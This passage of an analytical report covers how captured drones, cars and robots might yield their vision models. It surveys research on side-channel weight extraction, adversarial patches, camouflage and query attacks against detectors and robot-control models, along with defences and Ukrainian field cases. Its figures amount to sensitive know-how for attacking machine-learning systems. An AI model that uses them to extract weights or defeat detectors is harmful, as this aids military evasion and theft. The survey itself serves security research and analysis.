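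Simpler chips are easier targets. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues copied entire networks from a microcontroller, a small chip with far less parallel computation than a Jetson. They used radio emissions only to tell when individual units in the network switched on or off, then calculated the weights from that using algebra. Their copy of a network with 1.7 million parameters gave the same answer as the original on 93.2% of inputs, and their copy of a shortened version of MobileNet, a vision network designed for small devices, did so on 88.4%. They needed to know the architecture, but they did not need the training images or a practice device.

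This is the strongest evidence that a finder could obtain a useful model through a side channel alone. It applies best to machines with very small computers, such as palm-sized drones. The networks also used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, which are rounded much less than the 16-bit numbers in the simulation.

Exact recovery remains very limited even on such chips. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one weight exactly, with a 99% success rate from 171 recordings. It was the first weight used by a tiny four-layer network on a 7.37-megahertz processor, which runs at about a hundredth of the speed of the Jetson boards. They had first made 50,000 practice recordings on the same board with known weights.

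Side channels are even less promising for stealing frontier weights, and a thief would do much better to copy the files. *Kraken* also reports an experiment with a language model of about a billion weights on a desktop graphics card. The researchers tried to identify single weights with an antenna a metre away, behind glass. They used two million recordings and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each one. In the three cases they show, the true value ranked between first and twelfth out of 5,106 candidates. They say that exploiting this is not yet practical. Qaiss and colleagues likewise doubt that their methods would scale to large language models, citing as an example GPT-3, a 2020 model with 96 layers.

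### Fielded machines and state laboratories

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the board, the model and the protections, so their results can't be used to estimate how often makers of real cars, robots and weapons leave the model readable. The phone surveys give the nearest figures, but an arms manufacturer has stronger reasons than an app developer to encrypt its files. Even so, a drone computer in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted.

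That missing figure is likely to affect *p* more than any advance in side-channel research. Suppose that half of all captured machines have readable files, and that a captor has a 1% chance of recovering the weights from each of the others. Then *p* is 50.5%. Doubling that chance to 2% raises *p* to only 51%. If makers instead encrypted and protected every model, *p* would fall to 1%.

A state laboratory would have little reason to publish, so its abilities are also hard to judge. More computers would shorten the search for each weight, as *BarraCUDA* suggests, but they would not restore information that rounding has removed. Qaiss and colleagues think that recovering a full model in practice will take new techniques, not just better measurements and more recordings.

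A state could also use methods other than power analysis. Coqueret and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers extracted VGG-11 and ResNet-34, which is deeper than the ResNet-18 on which the simulated attacker failed. The researchers induced faults to recover some of the bits of the weights, then used training to fill in the rest. They needed some of the original training or test data, which a captor may not have. But the result means that a laboratory with the chip might recover a deep network's weights even where power analysis fails.

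Even a successful laboratory would need time, and ten days of recording would take up a third of a monthly update cycle.

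## Laboratory tests of countermeasures built with and without the weights

Several laboratories have measured how much white-box attacks, which use the target model's own weights, outperform transfer attacks, which use a substitute model. Most of these tests used digital images.

### Why the weights help

A detector gives each possible object a score and reports the object if the score passes a threshold. For small changes to the picture,

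*change in score ≈ Σ slopeᵢ × changeᵢ*

The sum runs over all the pixels. *Changeᵢ* is how much brighter or darker the attacker makes pixel *i*, and *slopeᵢ* is how much the score rises for each unit of extra brightness in that pixel. A computer that has the weights can calculate every slope in one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The slope of the score with respect to each pixel's brightness is either +0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.02. An attacker who knows the slopes can make every change lower the score, for a total drop of 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.2. That would take a score of 0.9 down to 0.7. An attacker who guesses gets about half the pixels wrong, so the effects nearly cancel and the score typically moves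 by about 0.002.

Suppose the attacker has a substitute model whose slopes have the right sign for 75% of the pixels. Then 7,500 changes help and 2,500 hurt, for a net drop of 0.1. If the detection threshold is 0.75, the attacker with the weights hides the vehicle, but the one with the substitute doesn't. The attacker with the substitute could still hide it by changing each pixel by 0.04. Larger changes can compensate for a less accurate substitute until people start to notice the pattern.

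A real network's slopes change as the picture changes, so the attacker has to keep recalculating them. A painted pattern also has to work from many angles. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar features, so their slopes agree often enough that transfer attacks sometimes work.

### Weights, queries and substitutes

An attacker may also be able to run a model and see its output but not read its weights. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared this level of access with the other two in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They attacked vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They placed a natural-looking patch in view of a simulated robot arm and counted how often the arm failed its task.

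One of these models, π0-FAST, failed 14.5% of the time with no patch and 20.8% with a harmless one. It failed every time with a patch designed from its weights, and every time with one designed only by trying out candidates and recording the robot's movements. With a patch made by a transfer method, it failed 26% of the time, about five points more than with the harmless patch. OpenVLA, another public model, failed 100% of the time with a patch designed from its weights and 86% with one designed from queries alone.

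The query method took about 205,000 queries per patch. A sixteenth as many still produced a 49% failure rate in one test.

If a captured drone's computer still works but its model is encrypted, the captor could feed it pictures and record the results without reading the weights. Scaleout reports that its detector takes 30 milliseconds per picture. At that speed, 205,000 pictures would take less than two hours, or a little over a day if the captor tried each candidate on 16 pictures. The chance of getting a countermeasure from a wreck may therefore be higher than *p*, the chance of recovering the weights.

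But the captor needs detailed output. Han and colleagues had the robot's exact movements, whereas a car may show its driver only a sign on the dashboard. Someone who can only watch enemy drones in flight would get far too few observations.

Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker even without the weights. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) worked out a network's architecture from a record of how the processor used its memory. They built substitutes with that architecture and used them to make the original network misidentify objects as a kind they had chosen. This worked 75.9% of the time, compared with 43% for substitutes from the same family of networks and 14.6% to 25.5% for those from other families.

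That experiment used only digital images and had no attack with the real weights for comparison, but the weights could have added at most 24 points. Knowing the architecture gave the attacker most of the benefit, and if a drone maker uses a standard YOLO detector, that architecture is already public.

### Hiding from aerial detectors

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), which the US Army's research laboratory funded, makes the most direct comparison for vehicles. An image generator repainted cars in photographs to resemble things like grass, trees or buildings while lowering a detector's score. The table gives average precision, a measure out of 100 that falls when a detector misses vehicles or raises false alarms. Faster R-CNN and ViTDet are public detectors with different designs, and each served as the substitute for the other.

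| Detector under attack | Photographs | No camouflage | Designed with its weights | Designed on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Aerial | 98.3 | 22.9 | 11.4 |
| ViTDet | Aerial | 97.8 | 12.4 | 33.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ground level | 85.6 | 15.8 | 38.5 |
| ViTDet | Ground level | 91.4 | 15.9 | 40.0 |

In three of the four cases, having the weights lowered precision by a further 21 to 24 points. In the first case, the countermeasure built with a substitute model worked better than the one built with the actual weights. One likely reason is that the repainted cars resembled their surroundings, so the pattern worked partly as ordinary camouflage, which doesn't depend on any particular model. The aerial camouflage also worked on models that weren't used to design it. It cut YOLOv8's precision from 95 to between 19 and 25, and it reduced how often general-purpose language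 models that accept images correctly recognised whether a vehicle was present from 96% to about 11%.

Results for people are less consistent. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a clothing pattern for hiding from drones. In digital tests, a version designed with Faster R-CNN's weights evaded that detector 93% of the time, against 54% for a version designed on YOLOv8. For YOLOv8, the weights made almost no difference, with 67% evasion against 66%. The pattern designed on YOLOv8 evaded its close relative YOLOv9 only 14% of the time, against 56% for the one designed on Faster R-CNN. An attacker who knew only that the target was a YOLO model, and therefore designed the pattern on YOLOv8, would have done badly against YOLOv9.

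The design method can also matter more than access to the weights. An older method, UV-Attack, evaded Faster R-CNN 43% of the time with full access to its weights. The new method had a higher evasion rate without access to the weights.

Patterns transferred better between YOLO models in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. These patterns resemble military splinter camouflage, with straight-edged shapes in a fixed set of colours. On computer-generated people, they lowered the average precision of YOLOv10, the model used to design them, by 0.32 to 0.43 on a scale of 0 to 1. Across models from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, the average drop was 0.37, and the drops for individual models ranged from 0.18 to 0.51.

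But the same shapes lost most of their effect in different colours. An army could not simply recolour a working desert pattern for a forest, and fading or mud might weaken a pattern too. The Fraunhofer researchers did not test it on real clothing.

### From the screen to a moving vehicle

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tested patches on screen and then on the street. They had the weights of their target, an older YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. On screen, a patch on the car's roof cut average precision from 56 to 6. But a random patch of the same size cut it to 20, so most of the effect came from covering part of the car. Simulated changes in weather and light cut precision to 34 without any patch.

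They then printed roof patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and long strips to lay around the car, and filmed three cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. In digital tests, the roof patch had cut the car's detection score to about 27% of normal. In the street, the printed patch cut the score to 20% to 29% of normal for parked cars and 29% to 34% for moving cars, so printing and motion weakened it only slightly. In a car park the results varied more, from 21% to 75%.

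The strips were the best design on screen, where they reduced the score to 14% of its original value. Once printed, they reduced it to only 43% in one test and 75% in another. An attacker who had the weights but never tested outdoors would have chosen the wrong design.

These measurements compare patched cars with bare cars, not with cars carrying random patches, so they probably overstate the effect of the patch's design. The street footage was also shot from a fixed height. An attack drone gets closer and changes its angle, and a roof patch may drop out of view as the drone descends.

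Other physical tests are mostly demonstrations. In the US Army-funded study, researchers projected their camouflage onto 3D-printed model cars, and detection confidence clearly dropped. Han and colleagues printed a patch and placed it in view of a real robot arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped while the patch was visible and resumed when they took it away.

### Commercial cars

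Tests on commercial cars have to rely on transfer attacks because carmakers don't publish their models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They took three published methods for hiding stop signs and speed-limit signs, designed patches on two public detectors, and drove four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 past the patched signs. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed. Both successes were with stop signs and the same car model, and each worked in all three runs. The success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks.

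The researchers' versions of the three attacks had succeeded 60% to 99% of the time on the models used to design them. The drop to 6.7% can't be attributed entirely to lacking the weights, because a car's software does more than run a detector. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, even if it had been visible for only a second. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the patch has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time (0.9^10).

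Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with this memory included. Some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had the weights. This was a calculation, not a test on cars, but it suggests that someone who recovered a car's detector could still fail to hide a stop sign from it. (Anyone can buy the car, so the obstacle is getting the model out of it.)

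Memory makes false signs more effective, however. A fake sign that has a 10% chance of being detected at each of ten moments will be detected at least once 65% of the time, and the car will then keep it in memory. The same reasoning should apply to drones that track a target from frame to frame, as Scaleout's does, so a decoy may need to fool the drone only once, while camouflage has to work for as long as the drone is looking.

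### Retraining, varied models and extra sensors

Tests on robot models give some evidence of how well a countermeasure still works after the owner retrains the model. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed patches using versions of OpenVLA, then tested them on related retrained models and on π0, which has a different architecture. The table shows the percentage of tasks the robot completed in a simulator.

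| Model under attack | No patch | Patch designed on an OpenVLA trained in the simulator | Patch designed on the original public OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA with extra training for the test tasks | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| OpenVLA retrained by a new method, one model for all tasks | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA retrained by a new method, four specialised models | 97 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92 | 86 | 83.5 |

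Extra training gave almost no protection. The new training method helped more, especially when each model specialised in one set of tasks, and the change of architecture blocked nearly all of the patch's effect. When Lu and colleagues doubled the patch from 5% to 10% of the image, it regained some of its effect, and the specialised models' success rate fell from 61.5% to about 21%.

Nobody had retrained these models as a defence, and someone who included known patterns in the training pictures might do better. But if small detectors behave like robot models, old countermeasures may still work after an update that only adds some new training pictures. By the earlier estimate, the computing for such an update costs perhaps a few dollars for a small detector. Testing the new version and getting it to every unit probably costs much more.

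The owner could also install different models on different units. The *VFACamou* results suggest that if half of a fleet used YOLOv8 and half used YOLOv9, a pattern designed on YOLOv8 would evade 67% of one half and 14% of the other, or about 40% overall. A captor who recovered only the YOLOv8 model would therefore evade over a third fewer units than if the whole fleet used it. The owner could go further by rotating the models between units. Security engineers call this kind of continual change moving-target defence.

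This protection is limited too, because the pattern designed on Faster R-CNN would have evaded about 61% of the same mixed fleet, and a captor who recovered both models could design one pattern against both. The owner would also have to test and maintain every model separately and could no longer merge what the units learn into one common model.

A second sensor can expose an attack made through the camera. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, used the sensors in a robot arm's joints, which a printed patch cannot affect. Their software uses the joint positions to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compares this with the position indicated by the model's visual features. If the two disagree, the software searches for the part of the image responsible and stops the model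 from using it.

In a simulator, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from 0–10% to 40–75%. Performance without an attack stayed within three points of normal. A real arm completed 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with both a patch and the defence. The method needs no retraining, but it needs a calibrated camera, an accurate model of the arm's shape and some extra computing when it raises an alarm.

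Wang, Xu and Li also gave a simulated attacker full knowledge of the defence, as a captor might have. The patches that avoided detection were about as harmless as random noise. But the defence works only against attacks that disturb the model's picture of the robot itself, so a patch that made a cup look like something else could get past it.

An attack drone has no arm in view, so it would need a different check, such as a thermal camera. An opponent would then have to fool two kinds of sensor at once, although the Fraunhofer paper cites earlier work on clothing that hides people from thermal detectors. The camera would also add weight and cost to a cheap drone.

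### How much the weights add

For drones that use detectors from public families, having the weights usually adds between 0 and 40 percentage points to a countermeasure's effect compared with using a good public substitute, and typically about 20. These results come from digital tests. On real vehicles, poor printing, dirt and awkward angles would weaken patterns built either with or without the weights.

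The captor can also test its designs against the model, which may be worth more. The two *VFACamou* patterns evaded various detectors from 14% to 96% of the time, and an army without the enemy's model can't tell which result it will get. An army that has the model can try dozens of designs before it paints hundreds of vehicles. A captured computer that still runs is enough for this, even if the weights can't be read.

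The weights may add very little against robots whose makers adapted a public model. A patch designed on the original public OpenVLA was only about two points less effective than one designed on a closer relative of the target. The weights add most when a machine's architecture has no public relative. On π0-FAST, the gap between the transfer attack and the attack with the weights was 74 points. Attackers could download π0-FAST because it is public, but they could not do that with an equally unusual private model. Commercial cars may also lack a public relative, though their sign memory could cancel much of the advantage of having the weights.

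These results also change the break-even estimate, which assumed that a captured model loses its value at the next monthly update. Some countermeasures will still work after the update, but mostly those that transfer well between models, and an army could probably have designed these on a free detector without capturing anything. A pattern that depends on one exact set of weights gives the captor a bigger advantage but is more likely to fail when the owner retrains the model. A large monthly gain *g* therefore tends to come with a short useful life *T*, which limits how much a captor can expect from countermeasures.

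## Field reports on captured weapons, cars and robots

Most laboratory work on recovering weights assumes that the maker has protected the model. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian investigators opened Russian attack drones that had no such protection and read what was stored on them. Few such cases are public, and the military ones come mostly from one side of one war, but they are the best available evidence of what captors do with real machines.

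The table summarises the public accounts discussed here. "No report" means only that they describe no such case, and a captor who succeeded would often have good reason to keep it secret.

| Machine | Weights or code read? | Reused? | Countermeasure? | Passed to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Molniya drones, 2026 | Code and terrain images; weights not mentioned | No report | No report | Findings published, but no report of shared files |
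| Russian V2U and Shahed drones, 2025 | Hardware identified; no clear report of code | No report | No report | Parts lists published |
| US-made Hornet drone, 2026 | Reportedly not | No report | Striped trucks appeared, with no proven link | No report |
| US Dive-LD underwater vehicle, 2026 | Unknown | No report | No report | No report |
| Tesla cars, 2019–2023 | Yes, by researchers | No report | Yes, in tests | Findings published |
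| Unitree humanoid robot, 2025 | Some software; no report of weights | No report | No report | Findings published |

### A readable drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to clear an apartment building and exploded against a wall, killing three people. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, for The New York Times, that human operators had sent the drone to the station but its software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. An analyst at CSIS told him that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

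The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, from the same family of onboard computers as the one in the Swedish test drone. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the module was not encrypted. They could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and examine code that revealed which kinds of target it was trained to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that modules from intact test drones had no encryption either. The lack of encryption was therefore probably common to the whole test programme.

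None of these accounts mentions weights. But a drone can't recognise a propane tank without them, and this one had no antenna to receive them, so a copy must have been on board. Investigators who could open the other files could very probably copy the weights too. The "coding" the officials described may have been just a list of categories, which developers often keep in a plain text file beside the model.

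Even a list like that was useful. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that a chip on a board proves only that the hardware was there. A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone used AI either, because drones can fly to stored coordinates without AI. The code showed what the computer was for. It is also evidence about Russian intentions, since a drone trained to recognise petrol-station equipment did not hit a petrol station by mistaking it for a military depot.

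A defender could act on this without using the weights, for example by screening the tanks from view. It is not publicly known whether Zaporizhzhia did so. DroneXL cites a CNN report that Russian drones hit the city's petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. People may have been steering many of those drones, so we can't tell from this figure whether reading the module helped.

Ukraine would gain little from reusing the model. Its forces attack Russian fuel sites, so a fuel-tank detector would be of some use, but they already have their own systems. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the Times investigation, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently.

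The way Russia trained the model may lower its value further. A Ukrainian drone expert, Vadym Kushnikov, told Kramer that the system had been "trained in virtual reality". If simulated pictures are good enough, a captor can train its own detector without photographing targets under fire, and captured weights save it even less. (The drone did fly into a wall, so perhaps they weren't quite good enough.)

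All of this evidence comes from one newspaper investigation, which the other outlets largely retell, and its main witnesses are officials of a country at war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but this does not establish what was stored on them. Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, though the reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones.

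However, by talking, the officials let Russian engineers know that Ukraine can read these modules, and the engineers can now encrypt the next batch. The city's air defence commander, Serhiy Minaiev, said that Russia was looking for the system's mistakes to fix them, so the model may well have changed since. Kramer calls the system experimental, and a version for mass use might be better protected.

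In the break-even formula, *p* is close to 1 for a fleet like this once one computer survives a crash. But the case includes no figure for *g*, the monthly gain, and there are hints that *T*, the useful life, could be short.

### The same computer in other Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators had been finding Jetson modules in Russian weapons for more than a year before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) documents them in four types of weapon.

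| Weapon | Findings made public | What investigators found besides the module |
|---|---|---|
| V2U attack drone | June 2025 | Camera, 128-gigabyte drive, laser rangefinder, mobile-network router |
| Shahed-136, MS series | June 2025 | Infrared camera, radio modem, jam-resistant satellite navigation |
| S-71M cruise missile | August 2026 | Other electronics, but nothing public about the software |
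| Molniya attack drone | July–August 2026 | Terrain images and readable targeting code |

For the first three, claims about AI are based on their parts and behaviour. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service concluded that the V2U navigates by comparing its camera view with pictures stored on its drive. The service also said the drone could search for and choose targets by itself. The article presents this as a Ukrainian claim, with the caveat "if these reports are true".

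One V2U attack shows how much outsiders have to guess when they can't read a drone's software. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, after apparently detecting vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Before attacking, they formed a circle, using colours painted on their wings to recognise one another. If the targets were civilian and the drones chose them, Long War Journal suggests that the model may have misclassified civilian vehicles as military ones, or its makers may have programmed it to attack both. A readable module with a list of target categories, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, could help show which explanation is right.

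Accounts of the V2U also conflict on whether a person can steer it. The 2025 teardown found a router with a Ukrainian SIM card and concluded that an operator could fly the drone by video over the mobile network. CSIS reported in April 2026 that intercepted V2Us lacked the components needed for operator control, but in November 2026 Militarnyi again listed a two-way mobile link. The accounts probably differ because Russia has built several versions, since photographs show the design changing over time. A captor who has extracted the model from one V2U therefore can't assume that the next contains the same model.

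Beskrestnov estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2U drones a day, or roughly 900 to 1,500 a month. If only one wreck in a hundred contained a working computer, Ukraine would have had 9 to 15 working computers each month. The captor is therefore limited by whether the files are readable and how often Russia changes them, not by a shortage of wrecks.

Ukrainian specialists found similar evidence in a Shahed drone shot down over Sumy region. Its computer could compare camera images with stored models of targets, according to *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025). "Models" may mean reference pictures, neural networks or both. The drone also had an infrared camera, which is a more practical clue because it suggests that paint alone might not hide a target.

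The missile finding is the weakest of the four as evidence of AI. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) concludes only that the module "may indicate" AI in the S-71M. The publication's purpose was to trace foreign components, which Ukraine's intelligence service lists on a public website so that partner governments can try to cut off the supply. DroneXL reports that the module dated from about March 2025, so it went from the factory to a captured Russian weapon in less than a year and a half.

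The best-documented use of these captured computers is sanctions work, which doesn't involve the model. That work doesn't seem to have stopped Russia from getting the computers. Nvidia told Kramer that it does not sell the module in Russia but that resellers offer it widely.

### The Hornet and its missing software

The Hornet is a US-made attack drone from Swift Beat, a company tied to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ukraine uses it to destroy trucks on roads 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. In May 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russian forces had captured one and taken it apart, but had not obtained the software that makes it work.

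This is close to the Gillis' argument about fighter aircraft, that the captor has the object but still lacks the capability. But Euromaidan Press relies on another Ukrainian outlet, Defense Express, and does not explain how anyone outside Russia knows what the Russian engineers found. Ukraine and the manufacturer both benefit if people believe the software is safe. Russia would also benefit from that belief if it had copied the software and wanted to use it secretly.

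Some of the software must have been on the drone. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, describes an attack in which the operator selects an object that AI may have flagged and the drone then dives at it without further help, which requires onboard tracking software. The maker may have encrypted that software, or the crash may have destroyed it. The software that flags targets could run elsewhere, because Ukrainian crews have reportedly fitted Hornets with Starlink satellite terminals, which could send live video to a larger computer. The claim that Russia has no software could therefore be true whether the target detector runs on the drone or remotely. If it runs remotely, Russia could not get it by capturing more Hornets.

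The airframe also looks hard to reuse. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that Russian military commentators consider the drone very well built and note that it uses aviation-grade materials and components instead of ordinary commercial ones. The article also says the makers quickly add changes based on operational experience. If they update the software as quickly, a Russian copy would soon be out of date.

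Anyone can buy the Molniya's computer for a few hundred dollars, and whoever found it could read its files. A captured Hornet, by contrast, reportedly yields an airframe that is difficult to copy and no usable files. What one army gets from captured weapons is therefore a poor guide to what another army will get.

### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

Within weeks of the Hornet report, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (31 May 2026), an article on the Russian site www1.ru, said the paint on one KAMAZ truck was meant to counter the Hornet's optics. The timing could suggest that Russia had found a weakness in the captured drone and painted its trucks to exploit it.

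The timing doesn't show that the teardown led to the stripes. Kyiv Post's *Russia Says New US-Linked Drone Used in Ukrainian Attack for First Time* reports that officials found fragments after an attack in early March, so Russia had Hornet wreckage earlier. Ukraine was also stepping up its strikes on supply roads when the stripes appeared. More strikes would lead to more captured drones and more frightened truck crews, even if the crews had never heard of the teardown. The Russian article names the Hornet as the threat but doesn't say that anyone used its software to design the stripes.

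Russia had also used the idea before. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares the stripes with the old tyres that Russia began laying on its bombers in about August 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained in 2024 that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft from above when tyres cover its wings. The tyres seem meant to counter weapons that match sensor images against stored ones. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases as decoys, according to RFE/RL. All of these measures can be devised without an enemy's model weights.

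Stripes can fool a detector even if the people painting them don't have its weights, because of how detectors learn. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to connect colours, textures and patterns with the labels on its training pictures. For Russian trucks, dark green paint and the letter Z would be obvious clues. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, said that dazzle paint pushes the vehicle "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the training pictures. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, calls this weakness brittleness. It affects any detector trained on plain trucks.

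The paint jobs also look improvised. Newdick describes at least two designs, one with roughly straight stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. A pattern calculated from weights usually has to be reproduced fairly carefully, and the Fraunhofer researchers found that theirs lost most of its effect when the colours changed. This doesn't rule out a captured model, because someone with a working Hornet computer could have tested it on pictures of crudely striped trucks and found that crude stripes were enough.

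#### How long stripes last

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly. He told RFE/RL that the drone's owner would need thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles to retrain the detector, and that the other side could then change the paint and start the cycle again. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, said the Russians were testing new camouflage and "we are continuously adapting too", but would not give details.

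The cycle may favour the drones. Newdick notes that developers can train vision models quickly in a digital environment, so they could add stripes to their existing pictures of trucks. Once the new detector works, the owner can send it to every drone as a file, whereas a new paint scheme means repainting every truck. But Newdick doubts that training could cover an unlimited variety of patterns, and recalls Moore's warning that programmers could put enormous effort into computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

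A more basic problem with stripes is that people can see them. Newdick points out that striped trucks are far more conspicuous than plain green ones, and that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. On roads that military and civilian vehicles share, the stripes would also help an operator decide which trucks are legitimate targets. The truck may look much the same as before on infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths.

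How well the stripes work therefore depends on how much of the work people still do. Brave1's spokesperson said that a human always authorises Ukrainian strikes. If so, stripes can help only earlier, when software scans the road and alerts the operator. Once a person has noticed the truck, the paint has mostly failed, and its high-contrast edges might help tracking software stay locked on. Stripes would be more useful against drones that search with nobody watching.

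#### Whether the stripes worked

UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) reports that Mykola Kolesnyk, a Ukrainian drone commander, said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes in any way. He gave no figures, was speaking only days after the first photographs appeared, and would have been unlikely to say so if the stripes worked. In July the Texas laboratory was still describing the stripes' intended effect and reported no results. None of these sources compares losses of striped and plain trucks.

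Videos of burning zebra-striped trucks wouldn't show whether the stripes work either, because nobody films the trucks that drones fly past. Suppose drones hit 90 of every 100 plain trucks they pass and 60 of every 100 striped ones (these figures are invented). The stripes would save 30 trucks in every hundred, but Ukraine would still have 60 burning striped trucks to film.

If the white stripes do work, even briefly, an army gains less from capturing a model, because it can get part of the same benefit with paint and no computer.

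### An American underwater vehicle in Iran

Iran may have captured a far more expensive machine, a US Navy Dive-LD, which is an autonomous underwater vehicle about six metres long made by the US company Anduril. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*, which cites a Reuters report of 9 September 2026, the vehicle malfunctioned while surveying waters near the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards recovered it. The US and Iran had been at war for more than six months.

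The Navy described the lost vehicle as defective and unclassified. Analysts told Reuters that it was unlikely to give Iran a decisive military advantage. Iranian embassies mocked the United States online, and the one in Hyderabad promised an "unboxing ceremony" by Iran's reverse engineers.

The Navy's statement doesn't establish whether the vehicle held a valuable model or whether its storage survived. A defect can leave a vehicle adrift without damaging its storage. "Unclassified" describes how the US government handles the information, and an unclassified vehicle can still carry a navigation or sonar model that its owner would prefer to keep from others. The label makes it less likely, though, that the vehicle held the Navy's most sensitive software. Anduril, which markets the Dive-LD as highly reliable, also had a commercial reason to play down the loss.

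A vehicle that breaks down and floats, unlike drone wreckage, may still have an intact computer. Iran's embassy in Ghana joked that this one was "still blinking", which is weak evidence that it had power. A working computer would let Iranian engineers test the model even if they couldn't read it. But this was a single survey vehicle. If the Navy has few others in service with the same model, a weakness in it would expose much less than a weakness in a model used on thousands of drones.

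### Cars and robots

Anyone can buy a car and spend months studying it, so cars show what someone with a captured device and plenty of time can do. The clearest public cases involve Tesla.

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese security team, gained full control of the driver-assistance computer in a Model S and studied its vision software. The team then looked for images that the car's networks would misread. One image, shown on a screen in front of the car, switched on the windscreen wipers, which depend on a network that detects rain. While the car was steering itself, three small stickers on the road led it towards the oncoming lane.

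Tesla replied that a driver can override the steering at any time and that it had already fixed the main security hole. The team had tested on its own car, and the report describes no attack on other drivers.

This is the only case here in which access to a fielded model clearly led to a countermeasure. In later tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, by contrast, nearly all the attacks designed on public detectors failed against commercial cars. The comparison is loose because the cars, years and tasks differed, but it fits the laboratory finding that access to the real model helps most when no similar model is public.

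Wrecked cars can also hold a lot of ordinary data. Lora Kolodny of CNBC reported in *Tesla cars keep more data than you think* (2019) that two researchers bought a crashed Model 3 and found unencrypted video of the crash and contacts from phones connected to the car. As with the Molniya's terrain images, the finders could learn a good deal without understanding any neural network.

Better protection has made attacks harder but hasn't stopped them all. In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin presented *Back in the Driver's Seat* at a hacker conference in Hamburg. They had gained full control of a later Tesla computer through a physical attack, and recovered code and a video that a previous owner had deleted.

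None of these accounts describes anyone running Tesla's networks in another vehicle. This is unsurprising, since the networks are designed for Tesla's computer and for Tesla's cameras in their original positions. A hobbyist who wants a driving model can download openpilot, a free driver-assistance system that includes one.

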